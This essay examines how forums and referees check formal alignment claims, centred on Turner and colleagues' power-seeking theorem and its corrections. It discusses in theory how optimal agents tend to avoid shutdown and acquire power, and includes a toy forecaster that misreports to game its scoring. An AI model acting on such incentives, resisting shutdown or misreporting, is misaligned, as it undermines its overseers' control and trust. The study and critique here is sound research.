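# How formal claims about AI alignment are checked on forums and by referees

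## Theorems, their verbal summaries, and who checks them

AI alignment is the field of research on how to make artificial intelligence systems, especially very capable ones, act as their designers and users intend. Part of the field is mathematical. Its theorems concern idealised agents: a machine that always takes the best available action, say, or one whose preferences never contradict each other. Many of these theorems first appear on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research with restricted posting rights, and on LessWrong, the larger public forum with which it shares its software and its posts. There, comments and a yearly review do much of the work that referees do for a journal. (A referee is a person whom a journal or conference asks to judge a paper before accepting it.)

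Few people who hear of a theorem read its proof, and most see only a title, an abstract or a sentence in someone else's article. A *formal result* is a theorem, its stated definitions and assumptions, and its proof. A *verbal summary* is a title, abstract or sentence that describes in ordinary words what the formal result shows. A *proof error* is a step in the proof that does not follow, so that the theorem as stated is unproved or false. An *overstatement* is a verbal summary that claims more than the formal result supports, which can happen even when the proof is correct.

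### A toy theorem about honest forecasts

Suppose a system has to forecast whether a server will fail tonight. It assigns failure a probability p and reports a number r between 0 and 1. The operators then score the report as −(r − x)², where x is 1 if the server failed and 0 otherwise. The system is *honest* if r = p.

According to the theorem, the system is honest if it chooses the report with the highest expected score and the report has no effect on whether the server fails.

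The proof starts with the expected loss, p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on r, and it is smallest when r = p.

Now imagine that the author posts this under the title "AI systems trained for accuracy are honest".

Checking the proof requires algebra but no opinion about AI. The algebra here is right, but it would be easy to introduce an error. For example, the argument fails if the operators score by plain distance, −|r − x|. With p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.3 for reporting 1, so the best report is 1. If the author claimed that the same argument worked for this score, that would be a proof error, and a reader could find it with one line of arithmetic.

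Checking the definition takes a different kind of reader. A system that reports exactly 0.7 but leaves out that its own software update caused the fault satisfies r = p, yet most people would not call it honest. The author can reply that "honest" is a technical term that the paper clearly defines, but that is a fair reply only to someone who has read the definition, not just the title.

The title also drops the theorem's assumptions. It replaces "chooses the report with the highest expected score" with "trained for accuracy", although training only pushes a system towards high scores and may not get it to the highest one. It also omits the condition that the report has no effect on the server. Suppose the server fails with probability 0.7 if left alone, but the operators repair it whenever the forecast is 0.2 or higher, and a repaired server never fails. A report of 0.7 then leads to a repair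 and a loss of 0.49, while a report of 0.2 leads to a repair and a loss of only 0.04. Any report below 0.2 leaves the server unrepaired and has an expected loss above 0.46. The best report is therefore 0.2, although the chance of failure is 0.7 without a repair and 0 with one. The theorem still holds because its assumptions exclude this case, but the title's broader claim includes it and is false here.

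A title that included all the theorem's conditions might be "An optimal forecaster under squared-error scoring reports its own probability, if the report cannot affect the event". It is longer and duller, which is surely part of why people leave conditions out.

### What a computer can check

Economists have argued about the same gap. Romer (2015), in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, used the word "mathiness" for writing that mixes words and symbols without linking them tightly, which leaves room for the words to claim something different from the symbols. In *Mathiness and Academic Identity*, Romer rejected the idea that mathematical mistakes are examples of mathiness. One of Romer's targets was a 2009 paper on economic growth by Robert Lucas. According to Romer's *Reactions to "Denialism"*, Lucas claimed that adding books to the model leaves growth unchanged. The accurate statement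 is that adding books leads either to no change or to a sustained change in growth, and the second possibility was lost when the mathematics was put into words. Romer worried that readers who cannot tell mathiness from real theory will stop taking either seriously, as buyers stop paying for used cars when too many are bad.

Software now removes most of the doubt about proofs. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. The volunteers used four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days before, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). They confirmed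 that the formal statement of the hypothesis was the right one, that the code compiled, that it proved that statement, and that the proof was valid.

Two of these criteria concern the statement, and they could be met within a day because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The journal article *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes it as the claim that all zeros of the zeta function except the trivial ones at negative even integers have real part ½. Specialists had vetted that wording, so Alpöge could not phrase the hypothesis to suit the proof. Two independent programs then compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.

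A Lean user could check the toy theorem with the same tools and be certain of the algebra. Lean would not check whether r = p deserves the name "honest", or whether a title describes the theorem accurately. Alignment theory also has few agreed definitions to compare with. When the organisers of ILIAD, an alignment conference, asked for comments on their plans in *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), one researcher complained of having no taxonomy even of the word "agent", and the organisers answered that they would love to see one. Readers still have to decide whether the definitions fit the words and whether the summary keeps the assumptions.

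### Comments on the forums

LessWrong started in 2009, and its team opened the Alignment Forum in 2018. The founders write that two decades earlier they might have built a conference or a journal, but that a forum could provide "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" (quoted in the EA Forum's entry on the Alignment Forum).

Few people can post directly to the Alignment Forum. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, the Forum's guide from about August 2021, some 50 to 100 members could post and comment without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts and comments to the Forum. To become a member, a candidate needs several existing members to be excited about their work; working on alignment professionally is not enough. Anyone else may submit a post or comment, and the site's team promises to decide within three days and to explain any rejection in at least a sentence. In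 the meantime, the submission is visible on LessWrong, where everything on the Alignment Forum also appears.

Readers of the LessWrong and Alignment Forum copies of the theorem may see different objections to the same proof. Someone who isn't an Alignment Forum member but finds the counterexample with the repaired server can post it under the LessWrong copy, subject to the moderators' check on new users. The same comment appears under the Alignment Forum copy only after a member or the team approves it.

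Votes decide much of what gets seen. Ruby's *LessWrong FAQ* (2019, since updated by the team) advises that an upvote should mean "I want to see more of this". A high score therefore doesn't show that a post is correct, though it is easy to read it that way. Votes count for more when they come from users with more karma, the running total of votes on a person's own writing. By July 2022 the site had added a separate agree/disagree vote for comments. The list of latest posts favours recent ones with high scores, which must concentrate attention on a theorem's first days. One user complained under the FAQ that late comments go mostly unread because readers stop at the top-scoring ones. If that is right, few readers will see a comment reporting an error that took a year to find.

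Authors can edit a post at any time, which makes errors easy to correct but means that a comment may object to a sentence that no longer exists. Authors with enough karma (50 for posts on their personal blog, 2,000 for posts on the front page) can also delete comments on their own posts and ban users from commenting there. The site also restricts how often heavily downvoted users may post and comment, as *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* describes. These powers help against spam and quarrels, but they could suppress an unwelcome counterexample just as effectively.

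The moderators also pick about three posts a week to send out by email. In January 2025 the list had over 30,000 subscribers, and typically more than half opened the message. If an author corrects an overstated title a month later, the emailed copies still have the original title.

### Reviews after the fact and reviews on request

LessWrong's page about its annual review describes it as "kind of like our site's peer review process". The review takes about two months each winter and covers posts that are between one and two years old. The delay is deliberate, to let excitement wear off and flaws surface. Users nominate posts by voting for them. Posts with at least two positive votes go on to a month of written reviews, and those with at least one review go on to a final vote. In *Are we full of bullshit?*, the announcement of the round that began in December 2025, the organisers ask reviewers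 for specifics, including any particular misunderstanding that a post seems to cause, which would include one caused by an overstatement.

In an invited review, an author, funder or organiser chooses the reviewer, sets the question and often pays. A foundation considering a grant can ask academics whether a group's theorems are any good, and an author can hire a sceptic to look for flaws. Whoever commissions the review can choose someone with exactly the expertise the work needs, but can also choose a friend. They usually also decide whether anyone else sees the review.

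### Referees

At a journal, an editor chooses the referees, usually two or three specialists. At a large machine learning conference, the organisers assign thousands of submissions to a pool of reviewers, using matching software and the reviewers' stated preferences. Both generally ask reviewers whether the results are correct, new and important, and whether the paper is clear. An abstract that omits the theorem's assumptions is partly a problem of correctness and partly one of clarity, and a hurried referee can miss it. The authors respond to the reports, and the editor or conference chairs decide whether to accept the paper. Most journals keep the reports confidential, while some conferences put the reviews of accepted papers online. After publication the text is mostly fixed, and a correction usually appears in a separate notice, which readers of the original may never see.

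The ILIAD organisers, who started their proceedings to bridge the forum and the academy, point out that a journal gets someone to read closely a manuscript that might otherwise only be skimmed, while a forum attracts the most interested readers within hours or days. Their first issue fell well short of the ideal journal. Its nine papers took more than eight months to come out, and people often reviewed work outside their expertise because the organisers had assigned each submitter two manuscripts at random.

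### Comparing the two

*Proceedings of ILIAD* records complaints from both academics and alignment researchers. Some academics find alignment research sloppy, hubristic and ignorant of earlier literature. Some alignment researchers find academics slow and "reluctant to publicly criticize misleading work". Both complaints bear on the factual question of whether forums or referees are better at catching overstatement.

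A theorem's history can supply part of that answer. We need to know what the checkers caught, especially whether it was a proof error or an overstatement, since a process may be good at catching one and very bad at catching the other. We also need to know how long after the first public version the first clear objection appeared, and whether the author corrected the title or only the body, since a footnote does little for people who only see the title. Finally, we need a rough idea of how many readers the correction reached compared with the original claim. A comment that refutes a theorem within an hour may do almost no good if the old title keeps circulating for three years.

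These cases don't give a detection rate, because they are known only where somebody noticed a problem, and the overstatements that everyone missed can't be counted. On LessWrong the unexamined share is large. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, users wrote 6,264 posts in 2023 and nominated 662 of them. Only 209, about one in thirty, got at least one review and a positive vote total, and exactly 100 people wrote the reviews. These figures cover posts on every subject, and ordinary comments are also a check. Still, the lack of a recorded objection to a theorem doesn't show that anyone checked it.

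The review's rules bias the sample a little further. In a comment on the December 2025 announcement, a user pointed out that a post with no reviews cannot reach the final vote, so a critic who writes the first review helps the post advance. Another commenter wanted a separate process for popular posts that turned out to be false, arguing that the existing one involves no attempt to falsify anything. Somebody replied that comparing early upvotes with the review's results already produces a list of such posts. That list would contain posts that fell out of favour, not necessarily posts that turned out to be false.

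Well-known cases understate how often referees catch overstatements. When a referee objects to an overstated abstract, the author rewrites it before the public sees the paper, usually leaving no trace of the catch. The overstatements that reach print are the ones referees missed. Forum corrections are public, so a collection of well-known cases would make forums look better than referees even if both caught the same share of errors. Measuring that share requires knowing how many errors there were to begin with, so some researchers who study refereeing plant errors in manuscripts and count how many the referees report.

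## The power-seeking theorem of 2019 and the comments that corrected it

In December 2019, Alex Turner of Oregon State University and Logan Smith of Mississippi State University announced a theorem in an Alignment Forum post titled "Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs". Turner withdrew part of that claim later that month, although nobody had found a mistake in the proofs. The post's title has changed at least three times and is now "Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs".

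Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Steve Omohundro proposed a version in 2008 and Nick Bostrom another in 2014. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to make people look happy would both have a reason to resist shutdown and acquire more computers, perhaps at people's expense, because doing so would help them achieve their goals. Sceptics thought the hypothesis projected human urges onto machines. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that AI "never needed to evolve" and so lacked the survival instinct behind the urge to dominate. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had published a formal model in 2016, but it assumed that the agents' goals depended on resources, and Turner wanted a proof without that assumption.

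### Markov decision processes and POWER

The "MDPs" of the title are Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of making decisions step by step. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. In Pac-Man, for example, the state is everything on the screen.

A reward function R gives every state a number, and a policy picks an action in every state. The agent adds up the rewards along its route, multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more distant rewards count. An optimal policy earns the highest possible expected discounted total for a given reward function, and V*(s, γ) is that total when the agent starts from state s.

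Turner wanted to measure how much an agent could achieve from a given state before anyone has specified its goal. Suppose we draw a reward function at random, giving each state an independent reward between 0 and 1. We work out how well an optimal agent would do from s, and then average over all the reward functions we might have drawn. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define

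POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The subtraction removes the reward of the current state, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The factor in front scales the total to the size of a single reward, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1. The capitals distinguish the measure from power in the ordinary sense.

In Turner's example, an agent can take candy or wait. If it waits, it can then choose between chocolate and a hug, and it keeps whatever it chooses forever. Once it takes the candy, it has no choices left, so its POWER is the average of one random reward, 1/2. If it waits, it can still take the larger of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. (With n rewards to choose from, the average of the largest is n/(n + 1).) Waiting leads to the state with more POWER, so in Turner's terms the agent seeks POWER by waiting.

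Most goals also favour waiting, at least for a patient agent. Such an agent cares only about the final treat. Each of the three treats is equally likely to have the highest reward, and two of them require waiting, so waiting is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. For a very impatient agent, the proportion is one half. In 2019 Turner called an action instrumentally convergent if optimal agents were more likely to take it than the alternative. In this game, the instrumentally convergent action is also the POWER-seeking one. The original post generalised this, claiming without conditions that optimal policies tend to seek power.

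### The last theorem

The claim rested partly on the paper's final theorem. Rohin Shah, a researcher at UC Berkeley, gave the clearest explanation of it in a comment under *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, the correction that Turner posted as TurnTrout on December 20, 2019.

The theorem divides the POWER of the agent's current state among the routes the agent might take from there. Each route's share is the probability that the reward function makes that route optimal, multiplied by the average reward per step that the agent earns in those cases. If one set of routes contributes 2K times as much POWER as another, it is at least K times as likely to be optimal.

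A reader of the original post asked where the factor of 2 came from, and Turner answered with an analogy about taxes. The western half of a city pays $99 in total, the eastern half pays $1, and every resident pays between 50 cents and $1. At least 99 people must live in the west and at most two in the east, so the west has at least 49.5 times as many. Turner's comment gives this figure as 44.5, an error that has not been corrected. The residents stand for reward functions and the taxes for reward. When rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, an agent on its best route averages between 1/2 and 1 per step, so a route's share of POWER determines its probability to within a factor of two. When the same reader asked about a move with only 1.1 times the POWER of another, Turner replied that it won't always be the more likely choice.

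The proof is sound, but the theorem is of little use for prediction, as the candy game shows. For a patient agent, POWER at the start is 3/4, the average of the largest of three rewards. Each treat is best for a third of reward functions, so each contributes 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Waiting leads to two of the treats, so it contributes 1/2. That is twice candy's share, so K = 1, and the theorem implies that waiting is at least as likely to be optimal as taking the candy. But calculating these shares requires knowing that each treat is best a third of the time, which already shows that waiting is twice as likely to be optimal. TurnTrout called the relationship "a bit tautological", since both sides depend on the same probability.

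The theorem also does not match the paper's title. The shares all belong to the POWER of the agent's current state. Readers would expect agents that seek power to head for states where they will have a lot of it, but the theorem does not compare the POWER of the destinations.

### College or trade school

Shah suggested an example in which the two differ, and TurnTrout based the correction on it. A school leaver can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. A trade school graduate can still go to college.

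Suppose that only careers give reward and that each of the three is equally likely to be the best. Two of them need a degree, and an agent reaches those careers sooner by going straight to college than by going to trade school first. Two thirds of optimal agents therefore go straight to college.

But trade school has more POWER. A college student can choose between two careers, which gives a POWER of 2/3. A trade-school student can still reach all three, which gives a very patient agent a POWER of nearly 3/4. At a discount rate of 0.9, the delay of going through college lowers this to about 0.70, which is still higher than college's POWER. Most agents choose college anyway because the extra career available from trade school isn't worth the delay to them.

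The example rules out any theorem that agents seek the future states with the most POWER. TurnTrout remarked that such a theorem would have been convenient, because knowing that a state had more resources would be enough to conclude that agents would pursue it. A narrower claim about very patient agents survived. Most of them stay alive in Pac-Man and delay the end of a game of noughts and crosses, because ending the game leaves them with one final state instead of many.

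### How the correction came about

Both posts date from December 2019, and the mistaken interpretation stood for less than three weeks. The correction credits Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, with pointing it out. Turner thanks Shah for detailed feedback over the previous summer, and the paper lists Shah as a co-author. Turner also thanks eleven other people for feedback on the first version of the post. Apparently most of these readers missed the mistake, or at least none of them objected strongly enough to stop it.

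In a comment under the original post, Turner observed that many people took the results to mean that agents seek out states with higher power. Turner called this usually right but sometimes false, and quoted a passage from the paper that gave the same warning. The post's title and summary had left out the warning and so overstated the results, but the correction states that none of the proofs are known to be wrong.

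One commenter, who had not read the paper, offered a good analogy for the problem. If states are players and goals are tournaments, POWER is a player's average performance, and instrumental convergence is the number of tournaments the player wins. Players with higher averages usually win more tournaments, but a player who keeps coming second can have an excellent average without winning any. Turner agreed that this was roughly right. Trade school resembles that player because it is a decent choice for nearly every career but the best choice for only one.

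Turner softened the wording of the post straight away. The title also gained the word "Often", apparently a little later, since the correction still uses the original title. A commenter on the correction still misread the theorem as saying that an agent seeks out the states with more power, as far as it can see ahead. Turner replied that the discount rate measures how much the agent values later rewards, not how many steps ahead it can plan, and added that gaining power is a good rule of thumb for an agent that can only plan a few steps ahead. Kosoy suggested another possible theorem, in which routes through powerful states are more robust when the agent's model of the world is slightly wrong. That would be a different reason to seek power and would need its own proof.

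### A counterexample and a wrong percentage

In the correction, Turner still saw a good chance of proving that, from any starting state, agents tend towards states that give them more control over the future. About a year later, after several hundred more hours of work on the theorems, he completely rewrote the post for LessWrong's annual review of posts from 2019. In the new version, he conceded that no such general theorem was possible and gave a new counterexample.

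The agent starts at state 1. It can go up to state 2, where it stays forever, or right to state 3, which leads to state 4 and then to a choice between states 5 and 6, where it also stays. The agent has less power at state 2, where no choices remain, than at state 3, where one does, under any reasonable notion of power. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the distribution F(x) = x², so a reward is below x with probability x², and high rewards are more common than low ones. The discount rate is 0.12, so the agent is very impatient.

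According to Turner, going up then has about a 91% chance of being optimal, and the vast majority of agents do it. The formula given in the same passage leads to a different number. Going up is optimal when R(2) is at least

Y = 0.88 R(3) + 0.1056 R(4) + 0.0144 M,

where M is the larger of R(5) and R(6). Since R(2) falls below any value y with probability y², the chance that going up is optimal is 1 minus the average of Y². The mean of Y is about 0.669 and its variance about 0.044, so Y² averages about 0.491. The answer is 51%, not 91%.

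The figure is wrong at every other discount rate too. Whatever the rate, Y is a weighted average of rewards whose means are all at least 2/3, so Y² averages at least 4/9. Going up is therefore optimal for at most 5/9 of reward functions, or about 56%.

The counterexample is valid. State 3 has a POWER of about 0.683, compared with 0.667 for state 2, but slightly more than half of reward functions favour state 2. This is enough to refute a general theorem, though the margin is small. With uniform rewards in place of F(x) = x², the share favouring state 2 drops to 49.8% and the example no longer works as a counterexample. The skewed distribution matters because a single reward exceeds its average more than half the time, and going right gives the agent something closer to an average. Turner and colleagues claim only that going up is more probable in this example, which is correct.

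The error makes the exception to power-seeking look far larger than it is, so it works against Turner's thesis. A reader can find it with a few lines of algebra, or by noticing that an agent this impatient mostly compares R(2) with R(3), which have the same distribution. The figure went through the annual review and is still in Turner's text.

### What the rewrite claimed instead

Turner replaced the general claim with conditions under which seeking POWER is more likely to be optimal. Both main results assumed that rewards are independent and identically distributed across states.

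The first result applies to very patient agents. If one action gives access to strictly more final outcomes than another, and the two sets do not overlap, then the action with more outcomes leads to more POWER and is optimal for more reward functions. This applies to the candy game but not to the school leaver, because trade school and college lead to some of the same careers. For a patient agent on the map with six states, going right is optimal two times out of three, as the result implies.

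The second holds at every discount rate but needs a stricter condition. One action must open up a part of the world that contains a copy of everything the other opens up, plus something more. Turner acknowledged that this may be hard to satisfy.

The rewrite also has a section on applying the theorems with care. To reach a random spot on Earth quickly, most people would start by driving to the nearest airport, but not if they had a private jet that could take them anywhere. In Pac-Man the simplified version of the first result does not apply at all, because the player can die now or die later and the outcomes overlap. (The full theorem, Turner wrote, does suggest that most patient agents avoid the ghosts.)

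These conditions would have kept a careful reader from the mistake of 2019. Turner makes broader claims elsewhere in the rewrite. One example, from a well-known AI textbook, is a small grid where the agent could end up in any of eleven states, including one that stands for shutdown. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so ten elevenths of reward functions lead a patient agent to avoid shutdown. From this Turner concluded that avoiding shutdown is convergently instrumental in any MDP that represents a real-world task and contains a shutdown state. The count depends on treating shutdown as a single state and on drawing every state's reward in the same way. Nobody trains a system on rewards drawn like that, and Turner acknowledged in the post that realistic tasks would probably not meet this assumption.

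The limits listed near the end include that learned policies are rarely optimal and that the results do not prove power-seeking is bad for anyone else. The list is followed by an analogy to someone who has good formal reasons to think that typing random strings would usually blow up their computer. That person wouldn't calmly start typing their thesis on the grounds that a thesis isn't random, but would type nothing until they understood the danger. This may be sensible advice, but following it means acting on the theorem in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

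### Other objections in the review

Andrew Critch, another co-author of the paper, objected to the word "convergent". "What, exactly, is doing the converging?" he asked Turner, since nothing about an optimal policy approaches a limit. Turner adopted "robustly instrumental" in both the post and the paper, and retitled the post "Seeking Power is Often Robustly Instrumental in MDPs", also dropping "Provably" from the title. The new term never caught on, partly because "instrumental convergence" was already established enough to have a Wikipedia page. By 2022 Turner had replaced it with "convergently instrumental", which at least makes clear that an action's usefulness is what converges. These changes in wording did not alter what anyone took the theorems to imply about AI.

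A more worrying comment came in reply to a reviewer who had praised the post for making instrumental convergence rigorous enough to withstand outside scrutiny. The commenter understood instrumental convergence very well, yet had "failed to understand this paper (after spending hours on it)", and later added that the post had been no easier. Forum readers can check a verbal summary only if they can follow the mathematics. Turner answered that most people had grasped the important parts, but promised to rewrite some of the post and offered to send a draft. Turner also planned to wait until the argument had passed peer review before pressing it on LeCun and other sceptics. Conference referees had already sent back one round of reports.

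In the most substantial review, the alignment researcher John Wentworth called the post excellent and its notion of power basically correct, but argued that MDPs were the wrong setting for it. An MDP treats the whole world as one undivided state with no separate objects, which makes it hard to describe resources, two agents competing for them, or an action that changes only a small part of the world. Wentworth preferred models with parts, such as networks of variables that influence each other. In a strategy game, armies and buildings come and go, and over long periods only a few resource counts matter, so any agent that wants to control the distant future has to compete for those resources. On this view, the structure of the world explains instrumental convergence, and one could describe that structure without mentioning agents.

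Turner accepted the criticism with delight and said such reviews were rarer than they should be, including for academic papers. Turner also defended the theorems by comparing them to the Sylow theorems in algebra, which let anyone who knows how many elements a group has work out a good deal about its internal structure. The power-seeking theorems are similarly useful to someone who knows the broad shape of an MDP, though finding that shape is a separate problem. Turner also corrected a small overstatement by Wentworth, who had written elsewhere that an agent whose goals concern only distant things cares about what is nearby only through a certain summary of it. Turner added "if it cares at all", because some agents are indifferent even to the summary. The formal results remained limited to MDPs after the exchange. Wentworth had reviewed whether the model suited the question, but had not reviewed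 the proofs or the 91% figure.

Another commenter asked what would have happened if Turner had presented the same theorems as good news. The argument would be that irreversible changes are undesirable, that the theorems show optimal agents tend to keep their options open, and that perhaps we should therefore expect AI systems to avoid irreversible changes. The commenter did not think this version was better, but suspected that many readers would have accepted it too. The commenter concluded that nobody should change their mind much over results that leave so much room for interpretation.

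Turner's reply shows why the reassurance doesn't follow. In a tree where one branch has four leaves and the other has one, most patient agents take the branch with four. That keeps more options open for the moment, but all of the agents end up on a leaf with no options. With uniform rewards, POWER falls from 5/6 at the root to 4/5 on the larger branch and 1/2 on the leaf. Turner agreed that people shouldn't draw strong conclusions from the theorems, though for other reasons, since he had by then turned against the whole approach of studying optimal policies.

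The tree also fits poorly with the alarming version. The agent "seeks POWER" at the first step only in the sense that it loses less than it would on the other branch. Turner and colleagues prove something more general in an appendix: when γ = 1, staying put is always at least as good for POWER as any other action, so an agent cannot expect to increase its POWER by doing anything. This is because a perfectly patient agent loses nothing by delay, and its current POWER already includes everything it could reach later. In the discussion section, they write that they believe optimal policies of very patient agents tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of others, and they acknowledge that this is an extrapolation. But those resources are power in the everyday sense, and an agent could spend years acquiring them without increasing its POWER.

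## The power-seeking theorem at NeurIPS and its later critics

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, published the power-seeking results in 2021 as *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. By then Turner had rewritten the paper so heavily that he considered it a different one, and its main theorem no longer depended on randomly drawn rewards. Referees and forum readers examined the work over roughly the same period, so their objections are easier to compare than usual.

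### Shuffling the rewards

In the candy game, chocolate and the hug are available only after waiting. The NeurIPS theorem starts from any reward function and considers every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If the three treats have rewards 3, 2 and 1, there are six arrangements, and a very patient agent always goes to the treat worth 3.

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best first move |
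|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | take candy |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | take candy |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | wait |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | wait |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | wait |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | wait |

Waiting is best in four of the six arrangements. The same count holds for any three different rewards, such as 100, 2 and 1. When some rewards are equal, the agent may be indifferent, so the theorem guarantees only that waiting is better in at least as many arrangements as it is worse.

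To state this for any MDP, Turner and colleagues describe an agent's options by its visit distributions. A visit distribution gives the time the agent spends in each state under a particular policy, with later visits counting for less. State A contains a copy of state B's options if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every visit distribution available from B into one available from A. These swaps are the "environmental symmetries" mentioned in the abstract. If A contains such a copy, at least as many arrangements of the rewards give A more POWER than B as give B more POWER than A. Similarly, if two actions lead to separate parts of the world, and one part contains a copy of the other, then entering the part with the copy is the better move in at least as many arrangements as entering the other part. Both results hold at every discount rate.

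In the paper's main example, an agent can enter a room on the left or a room on the right, each with two corners beyond the entrance. In the right room the agent can stay in either corner or move between them, but in the left room it can stay in only one corner because it has to leave the other at once. Anything the agent can do on the left has a counterpart on the right, so going right is optimal at least as often as going left. With uniformly random rewards, a corner on the right has a POWER of 2/3, and the corner on the left where the agent can stay has a POWER between 7/12 and 2/3, depending on the discount rate.

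The candy game doesn't meet this condition. An agent that takes candy has it from the next step onwards, but an agent that waits cannot stay where it is, so waiting contains no copy of taking candy. Suppose we shuffle the waiting state's own reward along with the others, and the two highest rewards are equal while the rest all differ. When candy and waiting have the two highest rewards, an agent that hardly cares what happens after its next step is nearly indifferent between them, but takes the candy because it can keep it. The other arrangements balance out, so slightly more than half favour candy. Shutdown, like candy, is a single state that the agent never leaves. For shutdown, Turner and colleagues use a result about agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Such an agent cares only about the final outcome, and shutdown is one outcome among many.

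The word "tend" in the title refers to this kind of count. A designer who gave candy the 3 knows that the agent will take the candy, and the other five arrangements are reward functions the designer did not choose. Turner and colleagues point out that their results apply even when we know the reward function. They also observe that if the agent's only reward comes from shutdown, shutdown is the state with the most POWER. In that case the theorem adds only that most shuffled versions of the goal would favour something else. To predict what a real system will do, we also need to know how it came to have its goal, which the theorem does not address.

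### What the referees changed

The work was submitted to NeurIPS at least twice. In a comment under *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner described an earlier round, apparently that of 2020. Two reviewers were "extremely positive" and "quite persuaded". Another was very negative and, Turner wrote, "pointed out real shortcomings that have since been rectified", though he didn't list them. In *2019 review rewrite*, which announced his rewritten forum post, Turner reported that he had generalised the theorems, added rigour and taken great care over what they do and do not imply. The negative reviewer probably deserves some credit for these improvements, as do the forum readers whose corrections Turner acknowledged.

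The paper's 2021 title still made the unconditional claim that Turner had had to qualify on the forum. If a referee objected to that claim, it stayed in the title anyway. The abstract includes the missing condition, that the environment has "certain environmental symmetries."

In the paper, Turner and colleagues also openly address the step from optimal policies to trained systems. They call optimal policies "a reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents and leave extending the theory to learned policies for future work. The 2021 referees cannot have prompted this caution, because Turner had already quoted a similar passage in the rewritten forum post the winter before. That passage included the statement that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

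NeurIPS referees do raise this sort of problem. The meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), another theoretical alignment paper, summarizes the referees' reports and lists a concern about "the applicability of the results to current real world settings". The authors' rebuttal offered ways to address a different concern, that the conditions were hard to follow. The conference published the paper.

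In about June 2021, before NeurIPS had made its decision, a forum commenter who had spent more than 40 hours on successive versions of Turner's paper objected to its title. The commenter wrote that nobody should cite the paper as a formal proof of a core alignment argument, even if NeurIPS accepted it, and that the title could still give that impression. One influential critic of arguments about AI risk seemed to have mistaken an earlier version for a formalisation of the whole instrumental convergence thesis. Turner replied that he had since talked to that critic, that the paper was hedged more carefully than most work he could recall, and that an author can hedge too much. The commenter had identified an overstatement, but neither the forum nor the referees got the title changed.

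### Optimal policies and trained systems

On the podcast AXRP in September 2021, host Daniel Filan introduced Turner's research as a way to evaluate how likely certain stories about AI are and how to prevent them. Its usefulness for that purpose depends heavily on whether real systems resemble optimal ones, and training may leave a system far from the optimum.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had told Turner on the forum that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. The exchange probably dates from 2020, because in it Turner discussed the theorems only for randomly drawn rewards. If so, it took place around the time of the earlier referees' reports and well before the later ones.

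Ngo argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complicated and tells us little about agents that exist. For a human, the optimal policy would be the best possible arrangement of neurons for reproductive fitness. A person who had it would presumably be born with vast knowledge, and nobody would study that person to predict what actual people do. Turner answered that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually. He conceded in the same comment that the proofs cover tabular algorithms, which keep a separate entry for every state and which nobody uses for serious applications. Ngo replied that almost none of these guarantees carry over to the methods people use, and that one can know useful things about a system without them. For example, he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the strategy game StarCraft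 but could still say that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world.

Turner compared the theorems to a physicist's spherical cow, a simplification that researchers can refine once they understand it. Ngo thought this simplification made the theorems about something else. Ngo called an optimal policy in a small MDP a cheat sheet, which resembles skill only because the case is so simple. I think Ngo had the stronger argument, although Turner's defence was reasonable as a research plan.

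 Nothing in it gave grounds to expect that conclusions about the simple case would survive the refinement.

Turner and Ngo made some progress. Turner proposed replacing the optimal policy in the definitions with whatever policy a given learning algorithm returns, and an appendix to the NeurIPS paper also relaxes the optimality assumption. Turner also argued that a capable algorithm would learn what people can already see, that an agent can achieve most goals better if it keeps running. Ngo's remaining doubt was about the agent's goals, since training might produce an agent that follows rules well but plans badly. Such an agent could do well on nearly any reward function without developing a drive for power. Turner called this a good point but a separate one.

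Turner later added a note to the exchange, writing that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening had been "a serious error" that made his own work "way less impactful". He still thought the theorems offered something interesting about the goals that a planning system represents internally, though not about optimal policies for a reward function. The most important objection to the work had appeared on the forum early and in plain language, but Turner took years to accept it.

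### Who decides what counts as a state

A second dispute on the forum, in late May and early June 2021, was about the MDP itself, because the theorem relies on counting states and someone has to decide what the states are. Turner was putting the new version of the paper online at the time, months before its publication.

Suppose the candy comes in eight wrappers, and the agent's designers record each wrapper as a separate state. The game now has ten final states, and eight of them are candy, so the top reward falls on candy in 80% of arrangements. A patient agent therefore takes candy 80% of the time, compared with a third of the time when there was one wrapper, even though the treats are the same.

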